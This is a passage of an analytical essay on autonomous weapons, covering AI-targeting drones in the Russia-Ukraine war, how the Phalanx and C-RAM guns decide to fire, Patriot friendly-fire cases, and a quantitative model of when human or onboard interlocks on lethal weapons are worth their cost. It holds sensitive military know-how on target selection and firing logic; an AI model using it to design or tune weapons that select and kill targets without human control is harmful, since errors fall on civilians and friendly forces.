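People are harder to classify than vehicles. In 2025 Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on footage from cheap cameras could not tell a soldier from a civilian. However, RT's *Такие технологии Россия применяет давно* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said in September 2026 that Russian systems can recognise a soldier by his weapon, and that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale. RT is a Russian state broadcaster, and it presented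 his remarks as an admission of Ukrainian backwardness.

Even if Beskrestnov is right, recognising weapons would not be enough to choose targets correctly. Through the camera in the example above, a rifle about 90 cm long and 5 cm thick would be ten pixels long and half a pixel thick at 50 metres, which is hard to distinguish from a spade. Police officers and hunters carry guns, and a soldier who is surrendering may still have one slung over his shoulder. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers both carry rifles, so a drone that relied on the weapon could not tell them apart, and near the front it could kill the attacker's own troops.

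### Whether such a weapon exists

Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews in early 2026 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. By August, Ruberry (2026) had reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believed Russia had killed people without a human in the loop for the first time.

Timing explains some of this disagreement. The interviews took place before Kokhanovskyy made his claim public and before the Molniya tests in Zaporizhzhia began. But Ukraine had already recovered V2Us without modems in late 2025, so the interviewees could have known of at least one candidate.

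They also applied a higher standard. "Jack", a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, said that fully independent systems are "extremely difficult to make reliable at scale". A drone could choose its own target a hundred times and still not meet that standard. "Walrus", another developer for the National Guard, said in the same article that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected more use within 18 months, and the events of that summer fit his forecast.

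There is still disagreement about what counts as the target. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and let the software choose what to hit there. If the station counts as the target, the drone can be described as a guided munition looking for its aim point. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute came close to this view when he called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". But nobody had marked a tank, so the strike counts as machine selection, though only within a site that people had chosen. If the reports are right, the V2Us that left their mission and the drones at Chasiv Yar had far more freedom.

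Claims that the July strike was the "first" need similar care. Bondar limits her claim to documented civilian deaths from Russian drones, so it does not rule out the soldiers at Chasiv Yar as an earlier case. The title of Dubow (2026), *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, omits those limits.

Weapons that choose their own targets now exist, so the statement that there are none is out of date. Jack's narrower point still holds, because neither army has shown that its drones choose targets reliably.

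### The missing error rate

Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes the number of wrong engagements per launch. Accounts of particular incidents mention ten drones at Chasiv Yar, seven V2Us in May 2025 and about six Molniyas on July 6, but none fully lists what the drones hit. One of the Molniyas hit a building. The recognition software worked well by its makers' standards if the others hit propane tanks, but it may not have worked at all if they fell in fields.

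The cases that become public are also a poor sample. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, which makes the drones seem less reliable than they are. Journalists write about the ones that kill civilians, so the drones also seem more dangerous than they are. Other successes and failures stay hidden, because a drone that destroys an army lorry as planned leaves little wreckage to study, and one that hits an empty field may attract nobody's attention.

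The counting is harder when drones select their own targets than when pilots do. A pilot's side can keep a recording of what the camera saw until the link failed. A drone without a link sends nothing back, so the army that launched it may not know what it hit, and the best evidence is in enemy territory. A drone's memory can preserve part of the record, as the Zaporizhzhia computer shows, but only if the memory survives the explosion and the other side can read it.

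Neither army has published a hit rate for drones that choose their own targets, so nobody can yet compare the benefit of machine selection with its harm.

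## Whether machine-speed defence needs machine learning

Navies have decades of experience with weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. The Phalanx gun, which went to sea in 1980, provides point defence, the short-range defence of a ship, vehicle or base against incoming weapons. It has been able to fire without anyone approving the shot since long before engineers were training neural networks to recognise missiles. Critics of confinement often argue that some firing decisions are too fast for people and that a learned component must therefore make them. Phalanx's record helps to show that these are separate claims.

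### How Phalanx decides to fire

Phalanx carries a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer on one mount. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, gives ranges for the version that entered service in 1988. An engagement goes through six steps:

1. A search radar scans the sky and measures the distance, direction and speed of each object.
2. The computer compares these measurements with fixed conditions and ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres.
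3. The gun turns towards the most urgent threat, and a second radar with a narrower view tracks it.
4. The gun opens fire at about 3,600 metres. Later models fire up to 75 shells a second.
5. The tracking radar follows both the target and the stream of shells, and the computer corrects the aim to close the gap between them. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* calls this closed-loop fire control.
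6. The computer judges whether the target is destroyed and stops firing.

The gun has an effective range of only about 1,490 metres, but it can open fire before the missile is that close because the missile is flying towards the shells. If the shells average 800 metres a second and the missile flies at 900, they meet about 1.7 km from the ship.

Published accounts only outline the conditions under which Phalanx fires. The object must be getting closer to the ship, and must either be heading for it or still be able to turn and hit it. Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust within limits. Phalanx does not check for an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, the coded radio reply with which friendly aircraft identify themselves.

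Whether an object can still turn and hit the ship may sound like a matter of judgment, but simple geometry can settle it. Suppose the object is at distance *s* and its course points an angle θ away from the ship. It can reach the ship along a circular arc if

*s* ÷ (2 sin θ) ≥ *v*² ÷ *a*,

where *v* is its speed and *a* is its greatest sideways acceleration. The left side is the radius of the arc it needs, and the right side is the radius of its tightest turn. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and can turn at 10 g has a tightest radius of about 900 metres. From 5 km away, it can hit the ship from any approaching course.

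Many friendly aircraft can also meet this condition. A jet that flies at 250 metres a second and turns at 5 g has a minimum turning radius of about 1,300 metres, so it would meet the condition at 5 km even if its present course would take it 3 km past the ship. A designer could tighten the test, but it might then exclude a missile that weaves on its way in.

In automatic mode, the computer completes the whole sequence. In manual mode, it recommends firing and an operator fires the gun. The operator can also break off an automatic engagement, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a Navy training text. The current version, Block 1B, has control stations where operators can look at a target and identify it before the gun engages, as RTX's *Last line of defense* explains. (RTX owns Raytheon, which makes the gun.)

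When a crew selects automatic mode, it consents in advance to attacks on anything that meets the conditions, so the mode switch is an interlock. But the crew has to set it in time. The frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987.

### What a five-second answer costs

Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article published by the US Navy, that guns of this type exist for responses that "exceed human reaction times". The time a person has to respond depends on the missile. Many anti-ship missiles, such as the French Exocet, fly a little below the speed of sound, at roughly 300 metres a second. The fastest low-flying ones, such as the Indian-Russian BrahMos, approach three times the speed of sound, or about 900 metres a second.

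| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from ranking (9,100 m) to opening fire (3,600 m) | 18 s | 6 s |
| Time from opening fire to impact | 12 s | 4 s |
| Time to cross the last 2,000 m | 6.7 s | 2.2 s |
| Distance flown during a five-second human answer | 1,500 m | 4,500 m |
| Distance flown during a one-millisecond onboard check | 0.3 m | 0.9 m |

If the computer requests consent only when the gun is ready to fire, a five-second answer comes too late to stop the faster missile, which reaches the ship in four seconds. The missile travels less than a metre during an onboard check.

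The crew has a better chance if the computer prompts the operator earlier. If it does so as soon as it ranks the threat, the operator has 18 seconds to decide about the slower missile and six about the faster one. An operator who takes five seconds can answer in time in both cases, though only barely for the faster missile. But if two fast missiles arrive together and need separate answers, the operator runs out of time.

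In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about one nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before a Phalanx destroyed it, according to National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun*. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in about six seconds.

Frank Kendall's warning that a side with a human in the loop will lose is therefore right for some attacks on ships, if he means a human who approves every shot. But the firing decision doesn't need machine learning to be fast enough, since Phalanx fires at machine speed by comparing a few radar measurements with fixed limits. A neural network could also produce a result in milliseconds, so speed is no reason to prefer either. Anyone arguing for machine learning in point defence has to show that trained software would choose targets better than fixed limits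 do.

Jamming doesn't show that machine-speed defence needs machine learning either. Phalanx has no radio link to an operator for an enemy to cut, although a jammer can still interfere with its radars. In trials aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, the gun picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands under heavy jamming noise, according to NavWeaps.

*MK 15*, the U.S. Navy's public description of Phalanx, mentions no machine learning in Block 1B. That version, which first went to sea in 1999, has a thermal camera and a video tracker for engaging small boats, helicopters and drones. A later software update might have added a trained component without changing the public description, but the gun was firing automatically years before such an update was possible.

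### Rockets, mortars and a crowded sky

The US Army asked for a land version in 2004 because rockets and mortar bombs were hitting its bases in Iraq, and the first two systems arrived there in May 2005. They are part of a network called Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM). Separate radars detect an incoming round and trace it back to its firing point. The network then sets off warning lights so people can take cover, and authorises the gun to fire.

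A mortar bomb is much slower than an anti-ship missile. One fired from 4 km away at 45 degrees stays in the air for about 29 seconds, ignoring air resistance. It comes within 2 km of a gun beside its target about 16 seconds after launch. NavWeaps gives a flight time of 3.69 seconds for one type of C-RAM shell over that distance, so the gun must fire about 12.5 seconds after the bomb's launch to hit it there. If the radars take four seconds to work out the bomb's path, a person has more than eight seconds to approve the shot. A rocket fired from closer range leaves less time.

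Raytheon lets the commander run the gun with a person in the loop, autonomously, or under the control of a larger air defence network, and this choice determines what the crew has to approve. The gun can also predict where an incoming round will land, so the defenders can ignore one that will fall in an empty field. This prediction uses the physics of falling objects and needs no training data.

A person can add little to the radar's identification of a mortar bomb, because few other objects fly along such a path. It is harder to keep the gun's shells clear of helicopters and transport aircraft. A helicopter at 70 metres a second moves about 260 metres in the 3.69 seconds the shells take to fly 2 km, so an airspace check has to protect the area each aircraft could reach, not only its present position. A fixed rule can do this if it has reliable positions for all friendly aircraft. If the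 rule misses an aircraft because it is not on the display, a crew member who relies on the same display will probably miss it too.

Shells that miss can also do harm where they land. At sea they fall into the water, but Raytheon warns that the Navy's solid metal rounds could be lethal around a land base. C-RAM fires explosive shells that destroy themselves after about 2,300 metres, while the naval gun's rounds can travel 5,500 metres. The self-destruct mechanism reduces the area at risk by more than four-fifths whatever the gun was aiming at, so it limits the harm from an error even if nothing detects the error.

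### When fixed rules choose the wrong target

Phalanx guns have killed and endangered people on their own side. In a 1989 exercise, USS El Paso's Phalanx hit a target drone and fired again as the wreck fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun locked onto the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the Missouri without injuring anyone.

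A fixed rule could have prevented both accidents by blocking the gun whenever it pointed at a friendly ship. The Missouri was about 270 metres long and between 3.7 and 5.6 km away, so it took up at most four or five degrees of the horizon. Blocking a ten-degree arc would have covered the ship with a margin and left 97 percent of the horizon open. However, the rule would wrongly block the gun if an enemy missile came from behind the friendly ship.

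In 1996, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. The review board found that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire too early. The accident is nevertheless often used as a warning about automation. A National Security Journal article introduces it as an example of what fully automated weapons can get wrong, though the same article reports the board's finding.

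The worst errors involved a larger weapon, the Patriot air defence missile, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait, killing its two crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how this happened. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path, other characteristics and the absence of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began descending to its base. Its IFF equipment had a fault that the crew did not know about, most likely a failed power supply. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of IFF.

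The Patriot crew made the final decision to fire. A symbol on their screen indicated that a missile was coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a limited view of the other aircraft nearby. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

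Human consent was a weak safeguard here because it depended on the computer's classification, and the crew had little independent information to correct it. A designer who wants a person to catch a machine's errors has to give that person another source of information, such as a camera, a second radar or a call to headquarters, and enough time to use it.

According to the American Forces Press Service (2004), US Central Command concluded that the failed IFF had led the system to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed the rules and were not negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but its list of causes included the rules themselves, the broad criteria, the training and the missing communications equipment.

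A second Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. Hawley's 2007 study for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 percent.

The same two errors were rare relative to the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Patriot therefore attacked one friendly sortie in about 20,000. To keep wrong engagements below 1 percent of all engagements in the same conditions, Patriot would have had to make fewer than one such mistake in 450,000 sorties. The same calculation would apply to trained software, because even very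 rare errors can make up a large share of engagements when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles.

Hawley traces the losses to decisions that designers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not incorporate the warnings. Developers had looked for technical remedies, including greater use of artificial intelligence, but the machine and crew together remained unreliable at telling targets apart.

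After the war, the British board wanted tighter criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board called for better IFF, protected corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control. It noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, which its crews did not face in Iraq. Most of these remedies improve the fixed rules or the information behind them, and none lets a learned component decide whether to fire.

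### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

The United States has lost at least four fighters to apparent friendly fire in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. The evidence so far points to pilots rather than automatic air defences.

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the night of March 1–2, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean a ground-based missile battery. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the jets soon after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The War Zone, a military news site, could not independently confirm the report but thought the damage to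 one jet fitted an attack from the air. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three losses only as friendly fire.

An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

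On March 9 an explosion, probably of a Patriot interceptor, badly damaged homes in the Mahazza neighbourhood of Bahrain. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) studied videos of the launch and photographs of the damage, and concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated interceptor had flown over the area. They attribute most of the damage to the interceptor exploding at low altitude, partly because they found no sign of debris from an Iranian drone. People under the interceptor's path were in danger even if the battery chose the right target, so a limit on flight paths over houses might have protected them when a better classifier would not.

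People also make such mistakes without automation. In December 2024 the US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that the Navy's investigation found insufficient joint training, weak internal checks and a lack of cohesion among the units involved. Adding a person to an air defence system does not guarantee fewer wrong engagements. The effect depends on whether that person has time and information that the machine lacks.

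### Birds and friendly drones

The critics of confinement have a much better argument about small drones than about fast missiles. A missile stands out by its speed and course, but a small drone may fly at 20 metres a second, about as fast as many birds. If a crew sets its gun's minimum target speed above that, the drones get through, but if it sets the minimum low enough to include them, the gun will also accept birds, slow helicopters and the base's own drones as targets.

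In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken the drone for an American one returning at about the same time (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). Both drones would have been approaching the base, so a rule based on speed and course could not have separated them.

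Fixed rules can use other information, such as a coded identity that friendly drones transmit or their return through an agreed corridor at an agreed time. But coded replies can fail, as the Tornado's did before its crew died, and an enemy who learns where the corridor is can use it. These rules also don't help with birds, which can't transmit a code or follow an agreed route.

Trained software can examine the shape of an object in a camera image or the way its wings or propellers alter a radar echo. Suppose a base's radar picks up 500 birds and two hostile drones a day, all slow and all heading its way. A rule based on speed and course flags all 502. If a learned component flags 95 percent of drones and 2 percent of birds, it reduces the list to about 12 objects, about ten of them birds. A person could look at each one, because a drone flying at 20 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover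 2 km.

The learned component does valuable work in this design, and the gun is still confined. With D for the fixed description and R for the learned component's output, as before, and H for "a person has approved the shot", the gun follows the rule

fire = D and R and H.

Adding R to a gun that otherwise needs only D and H can only prevent shots. R's errors are therefore false vetoes. It rejects one hostile drone in 20, or about one every ten days at this base. The crew could reduce that number by lowering the software's threshold, but they would then have to look at more birds.

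The argument for a learned firing decision is stronger against a large swarm with friendly drones in it. However, a gun such as Phalanx may run out of ammunition before it runs out of time to decide. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, which at 100 rounds per target is enough for 15 targets and about 20 seconds of firing, and reloading can take several minutes. Faster decisions would not let one gun stop 300 drones. They matter more for a defence with hundreds of cheap interceptors, or for a laser that can keep firing while it has power.

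### Learned turrets and interceptor drones

Engineers are now adding trained software to guns made to shoot down small drones. The American company Allen Control Systems developed Bullfrog, a turret that uses cameras to find drones and aims a machine gun at them. The company has said that it could operate without a person, but has also offered it with an operator who approves the shot. The software mainly helps by finding a small moving object and aiming at it accurately, which it can do just as well while an operator decides whether to fire.

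Interceptor drones, which chase other drones and ram them or explode beside them, have to cover much larger areas. Ukraine needs them ready across the country because Russia's long-range Shahed drones can approach from many directions, but Ukraine has too few pilots. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company Odd Systems was testing its own interceptor, told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors in 2025 still relied on a pilot steering through a camera. He contrasted them with Merops, an interceptor that already used AI, made by a company belonging to former Google head Eric Schmidt. He gave no interception rate for either kind.

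The Kyiv Independent's case for AI in interceptors is about the chase. Russia has begun to fit Shaheds with systems that make them swerve, and the interceptor's pilot has to react to delayed video and can't feel the wind. A target that accelerates sideways at 1 g moves about five metres in one second and five centimetres in a tenth of a second. A pilot with a one-second delay could therefore miss a Shahed that onboard software reacting in a tenth of a second would hit.

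That argument supports learned guidance but doesn't settle who or what should choose the target. Heat-seeking missiles have followed aircraft without training data since the 1950s, but an interceptor with a cheap camera probably needs a trained tracker to follow a small drone against cloud or ground. A person can still assign the interceptor a radar track before launch, much as an FPV pilot marks a tank. Davyd Aloian's plan would divide the work this way, with about ten people approving interceptions while the interceptors fly themselves.

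The 64-interceptor battery that Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building may go further and let its interceptors choose their own targets. Fixed limits on height, speed and area could still keep them away from most friendly aircraft, but would not protect a Ukrainian long-range drone that crossed the same area at the same height and speed as a Shahed. To spare that drone, the battery would need a reliable coded signal from it, a person who knew its route, or trained software that could recognise it in the few seconds before impact.

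## When a weapon with an interlock outperforms one without

An interlock that stops a drone from hitting a bus will sometimes also stop it from hitting a tank. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often each happens and how many missed tanks a commander would accept to spare one bus. No published rates are available, so any comparison has to start from illustrative numbers.

### What an interlock costs and saves

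Suppose an army launches many identical drones. For each launch:

- *h* is the chance of a successful attack on a valid target.
- *e* is the chance of a wrong engagement.
- *v* is the share of valid attacks that the interlock blocks (its false vetoes).
- *d* is the share of wrong engagements that it blocks.
- *L* is the cost of a wrong engagement, counted in successful attacks. If *L* is 5, the army would give up five successful attacks to prevent one wrong engagement.

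Without an interlock, the average value of a launch is

*h* − *eL*.

With an onboard interlock it is

(1 − *v*)*h* − (1 − *d*)*eL*,

so the interlock wins when

*L* > *vh* ÷ (*de*).

The numerator of that fraction is the number of successful attacks lost per launch because of the interlock, and the denominator is the number of wrong engagements it prevents.

A fail-closed link adds another loss. Let *a* be the chance that the link works when the interlock needs it. (The critics' formula used *a* and *h* in slightly different senses.) When the link fails, the drone attacks nothing, right or wrong, so the value of a launch is *a* times the value with an onboard interlock. The interlock then wins when

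*L* > *h*[1 − *a*(1 − *v*)] ÷ (*e*[1 − *a*(1 − *d*)]).

Let *h* be 0.7, *e* 0.05, *v* 0.05 and *d* 0.8. For operator lock, assume that the link lasts until the pilot has marked the target in nine flights out of ten. For a drone that needs consent just before impact, when it is closest to the jammer, assume that the link lasts long enough in three flights out of ten.

| Design | Successful attacks per 100 launches | Wrong engagements per 100 launches | Beats no interlock when *L* exceeds |
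|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock | 70 | 5 | – |
| Onboard interlock | 66.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Operator lock, *a* = 0.9 | 59.9 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Consent at impact, *a* = 0.3 | 20 | 0.3 | 10.6 |

Link failures prevent far more successful attacks than false vetoes do. The drone that needs consent at impact loses 50 successful attacks per 100 launches, and link failures account for about 47 of them.

Converting *L* into a level of confidence helps show whether a threshold is high. Ignoring misses, an attack on an object that is a valid target with probability *p* is worthwhile when *p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). A commander who insists on being 90 percent sure is acting as if *L* were 9, and should prefer an onboard interlock or operator lock to no interlock, but reject consent at impact. One who insists on being 99 percent sure is acting as if *L* were 99, and should prefer any of the three to no interlock.

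The table is based on an assumption that favors the drone without an interlock, namely that software alone finds and hits valid targets as often as a drone with a pilot does. If the drone without an interlock succeeded in fewer than 60 of 100 launches, operator lock would perform better even with no penalty for wrong engagements.

The table also understates the pilot's value, because it assumes that a person catches no more errors than a boundary does, even though a person can often tell a tractor from a tank. If the pilot blocked 98 percent of wrong engagements instead of 80, operator lock would beat the onboard interlock once *L* exceeded about 7.

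That assumes the pilot has information of their own. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) modelled a weapon that classifies objects and a person who makes the final decision. They measured the human share as how much of the uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's classification is known, so it is zero if the person always follows the machine. They found that this share is often low even when the person has major functions, and concluded that policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. A low share does not prove that *d* is low, because a person who catches every error changes few outcomes when errors are rare. But if the pilot mostly follows the screen and *d* falls to 0.2, operator lock beats no interlock only when *L* is above 7, rather than above 2.5.

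### Adding more interlocks

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists the outcomes for a weapon that either a person or a machine can stop. The weapon attacks a protected object, such as a hospital, only if both fail to recognise it. A mistake by either is enough to stop an attack on a valid target. Adding a veto therefore reduces wrong engagements and increases false vetoes.

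Each additional interlock helps much less than the one before. Suppose an army adds several onboard interlocks with independent errors, each with the values of *v* and *d* above. The first cuts wrong engagements from 5 to 1 per 100 launches and is worth having if *L* exceeds 0.9. The second cuts them from 1 to 0.2 but still blocks one valid attack in 20, so it is worth having only if *L* exceeds 4.2. For the third, *L* has to exceed about 20.

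*Avoiding Fratricide*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993), makes the same point about measures against friendly fire. Its chart shows total losses falling at first as the measures become stricter, then rising as the enemy kills soldiers who hesitate to shoot. The chart is a sketch and isn't based on data. The report also mentions an allegation that strict identification rules in the 1991 Gulf War let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, but the Pentagon believed a ground-launched missile had hit the jet.

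### One shot to save the ship

In a ship's last line of defence, a false veto can cost the ship. Suppose one successful shot saves it, and the navy values that at ten times the harm of a wrong engagement, so *L* is 0.1. With the other numbers unchanged, an onboard interlock is worth having only if

*v* < *Lde* ÷ *h* = 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 ÷ 0.7,

or about 0.6 percent. It may block no more than one valid shot in 175. By the rule that *n* trials without a failure support a rate below 3/*n*, engineers would need about 525 realistic trials without a false veto to show that it meets this standard.

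This is a strong argument against complicated interlocks on a ship. It is weaker if a fixed rule already fires at fast attackers, because the other interlocks can then block only shots at attackers the rule misses.

*L* can be higher than 0.1. If a navy counted only lives, *L* would be near 1 for a warship with 300 people aboard that shot down an airliner carrying 300, and *v* could then be as high as 5.7 percent. For a two-seat jet, *L* would be below 0.01 by the same measure, but navies consider more than lives. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) recounts how the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024, shooting down one and narrowly missing the other. The jets belonged to the aircraft carrier the cruiser was accompanying. The crew had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles, but the Navy's investigators still called the decision to fire "neither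 reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

The limit on false vetoes also depends on the ratio of wrong to valid engagements. In 2003, Patriot batteries engaged two friendly aircraft for every nine Iraqi missiles, which is three times the ratio assumed here. At that ratio, the limit rises to 1.8 percent even if *L* is 0.1.

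A second line of defence relaxes the limit further. If other weapons stop 80 percent of the missiles that one gun lets through, each false veto does a fifth as much harm on average, which has the same effect as raising *L* from 0.1 to 0.5. Armed forces already apply this logic in their firing rules, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The US Navy treats an aircraft approaching a carrier in wartime as hostile unless it can show otherwise. Fighter pilots defending a large area, with more defences behind them, assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have evidence that it is hostile.

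### What published trade-off studies found

The closest published studies, from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, concern wide area search munitions, which are small expendable aircraft that search an area and attack what their software recognises. The studies used calculations and simulations, not flight tests.

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, pointed out that a munition is used up even when it attacks the wrong object. He simulated two munitions that fly the same path in search of one target. In one version, each attacks whatever it identifies as the target. In the other, the second munition must confirm what the first has found, and then both attack. Where objects that look like the target were common and the warhead destroyed its target half the time, confirmation raised the success rate from 14 to 38 percent.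 Where such objects were a tenth as common and the warhead destroyed its target 80 percent of the time, confirmation lowered the success rate from 72 to 70 percent.

So a check can pay for itself in successful attacks alone, with no value placed on whatever the weapon would have hit by mistake. The illustrative formula leaves this out. Let *s* be the chance that a drone, after its interlock has blocked a wrong engagement, goes on to make a successful valid attack. The interlock then wins when

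*L* > *vh* ÷ (*de*) − *s*.

If *s* is 0.5, the threshold for the onboard interlock falls from 0.9 to 0.4. When there are many decoys, the threshold can fall below zero. If *h* is 0.4 and *e* is 0.3, for example, an *s* of 0.1 is enough for this.

However, Jacques's check was a second copy of the recognition software, and it needed a link between the munitions. A weapon with a fixed interlock gains the same benefit only if the interlock can block attacks on decoys, for instance because the decoys are outside its boundary.

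Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, came closer to comparing weapons with and without an interlock. They looked for the recognition threshold that maximizes attacks on real targets while capping attacks on false ones. A stricter threshold reduces both kinds of attack.

| Scenario | Valid / wrong attacks, no cap | Valid / wrong attacks, with cap | Valid attacks lost per wrong attack prevented |
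|---|---|---|---|
| One target, equally likely to be anywhere | 0.535 / 0.318 | 0.483 / 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Several targets scattered at random | 0.793 / 0.161 | 0.711 / 0.1 | 1.3 |
| One target near a known point | 0.615 / 0.385 | 0.057 / 0.2 | 3.0 |

The last column plays the same role as the threshold for *L*, and its values are close to those for an onboard interlock and operator lock.

The third scenario shows why a boundary can work better than a more cautious recogniser. The munition spirals outwards from the target's expected position over an area that contains nearly 400 false targets on average. To avoid attacking too many of them, its software has to be so strict that it rejects almost everything, including the real target. Kish and colleagues found that the munition does much better if it can stop attacking part of the way out. By their formulas, stopping at a fifth of the original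 radius reduces the number of false targets in the area to about 16. The munition then attacks the real target with probability 0.55 and a false one with probability 0.2. It gives up about 0.4 valid attacks for each wrong one it prevents, instead of 3.0.

A fixed radius is an onboard interlock, so this is good evidence for keeping machine learning out of the firing decision. But a fixed radius works only if somebody knows roughly where the target is.

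### Trenches, cities and swarms

Better recognition weakens the case for an interlock. If engineers cut *e* from 0.05 to 0.005, the threshold for the onboard interlock rises from 0.9 to about 9, because the interlock still blocks as many valid attacks but prevents fewer errors. But the surroundings can undo that improvement. Jacques expected far more false attacks when a munition searches for a command van near a motorway junction than for a missile launcher in a desert.

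Along a trench line with no civilians, a mistaken strike usually hits a decoy, a wreck or the drone's own side. Waiting is a serious handicap there. An American cavalry officer quoted in DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (1999) said that by the time soldiers are close enough to be sure of a target, "you've lost your advantage". If the army puts *L* at 2, a boundary that keeps drones away from its own trenches is worth having, but operator lock and consent at impact are not.

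Even the boundary blocks many valid attacks when the two sides are close together. Suppose enemy positions fill a strip 100 metres deep, and the boundary has to exclude the nearest 50 metres in case the drone has misjudged its position. If targets are spread evenly, the boundary blocks half the valid attacks and the threshold rises to about 9. Confused fighting at close quarters also produces more errors. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, friendly fire in US Army training exercises became less common as the range shortened, but rose again at very short range.

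Over a city both *e* and *L* are higher. If *e* is 0.2, an onboard interlock is better than none once *L* exceeds 0.2, and even requiring consent at impact is better than none once *L* exceeds 2.7. Ignoring the price of the drone, launching without an interlock does more harm than good once *L* exceeds *h* ÷ *e*, which is 3.5 here. With the interlock, the limit is about 17, however unreliable the link, because a failed link prevents good and bad attacks alike. An army that considers a wrong strike on a city as bad as 50 successful attacks are good should use neither weapon unless it can lower *e* or raise *d*.

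For an attacker who aims at petrol stations, *L* may be zero or negative, and the formula then gives no reason to fit an interlock.

Against a swarm, *a* must also account for the operator's time, because consent that arrives too late has the same effect as a broken link. If one person can judge only 60 of 300 approaching drones, *a* is at most 0.2, and individual consent outperforms no interlock only when *L* exceeds about 12. Losing a friendly drone is rarely that serious. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that a German frigate fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea in February 2024. Both missed, but a hit would have killed nobody on board.

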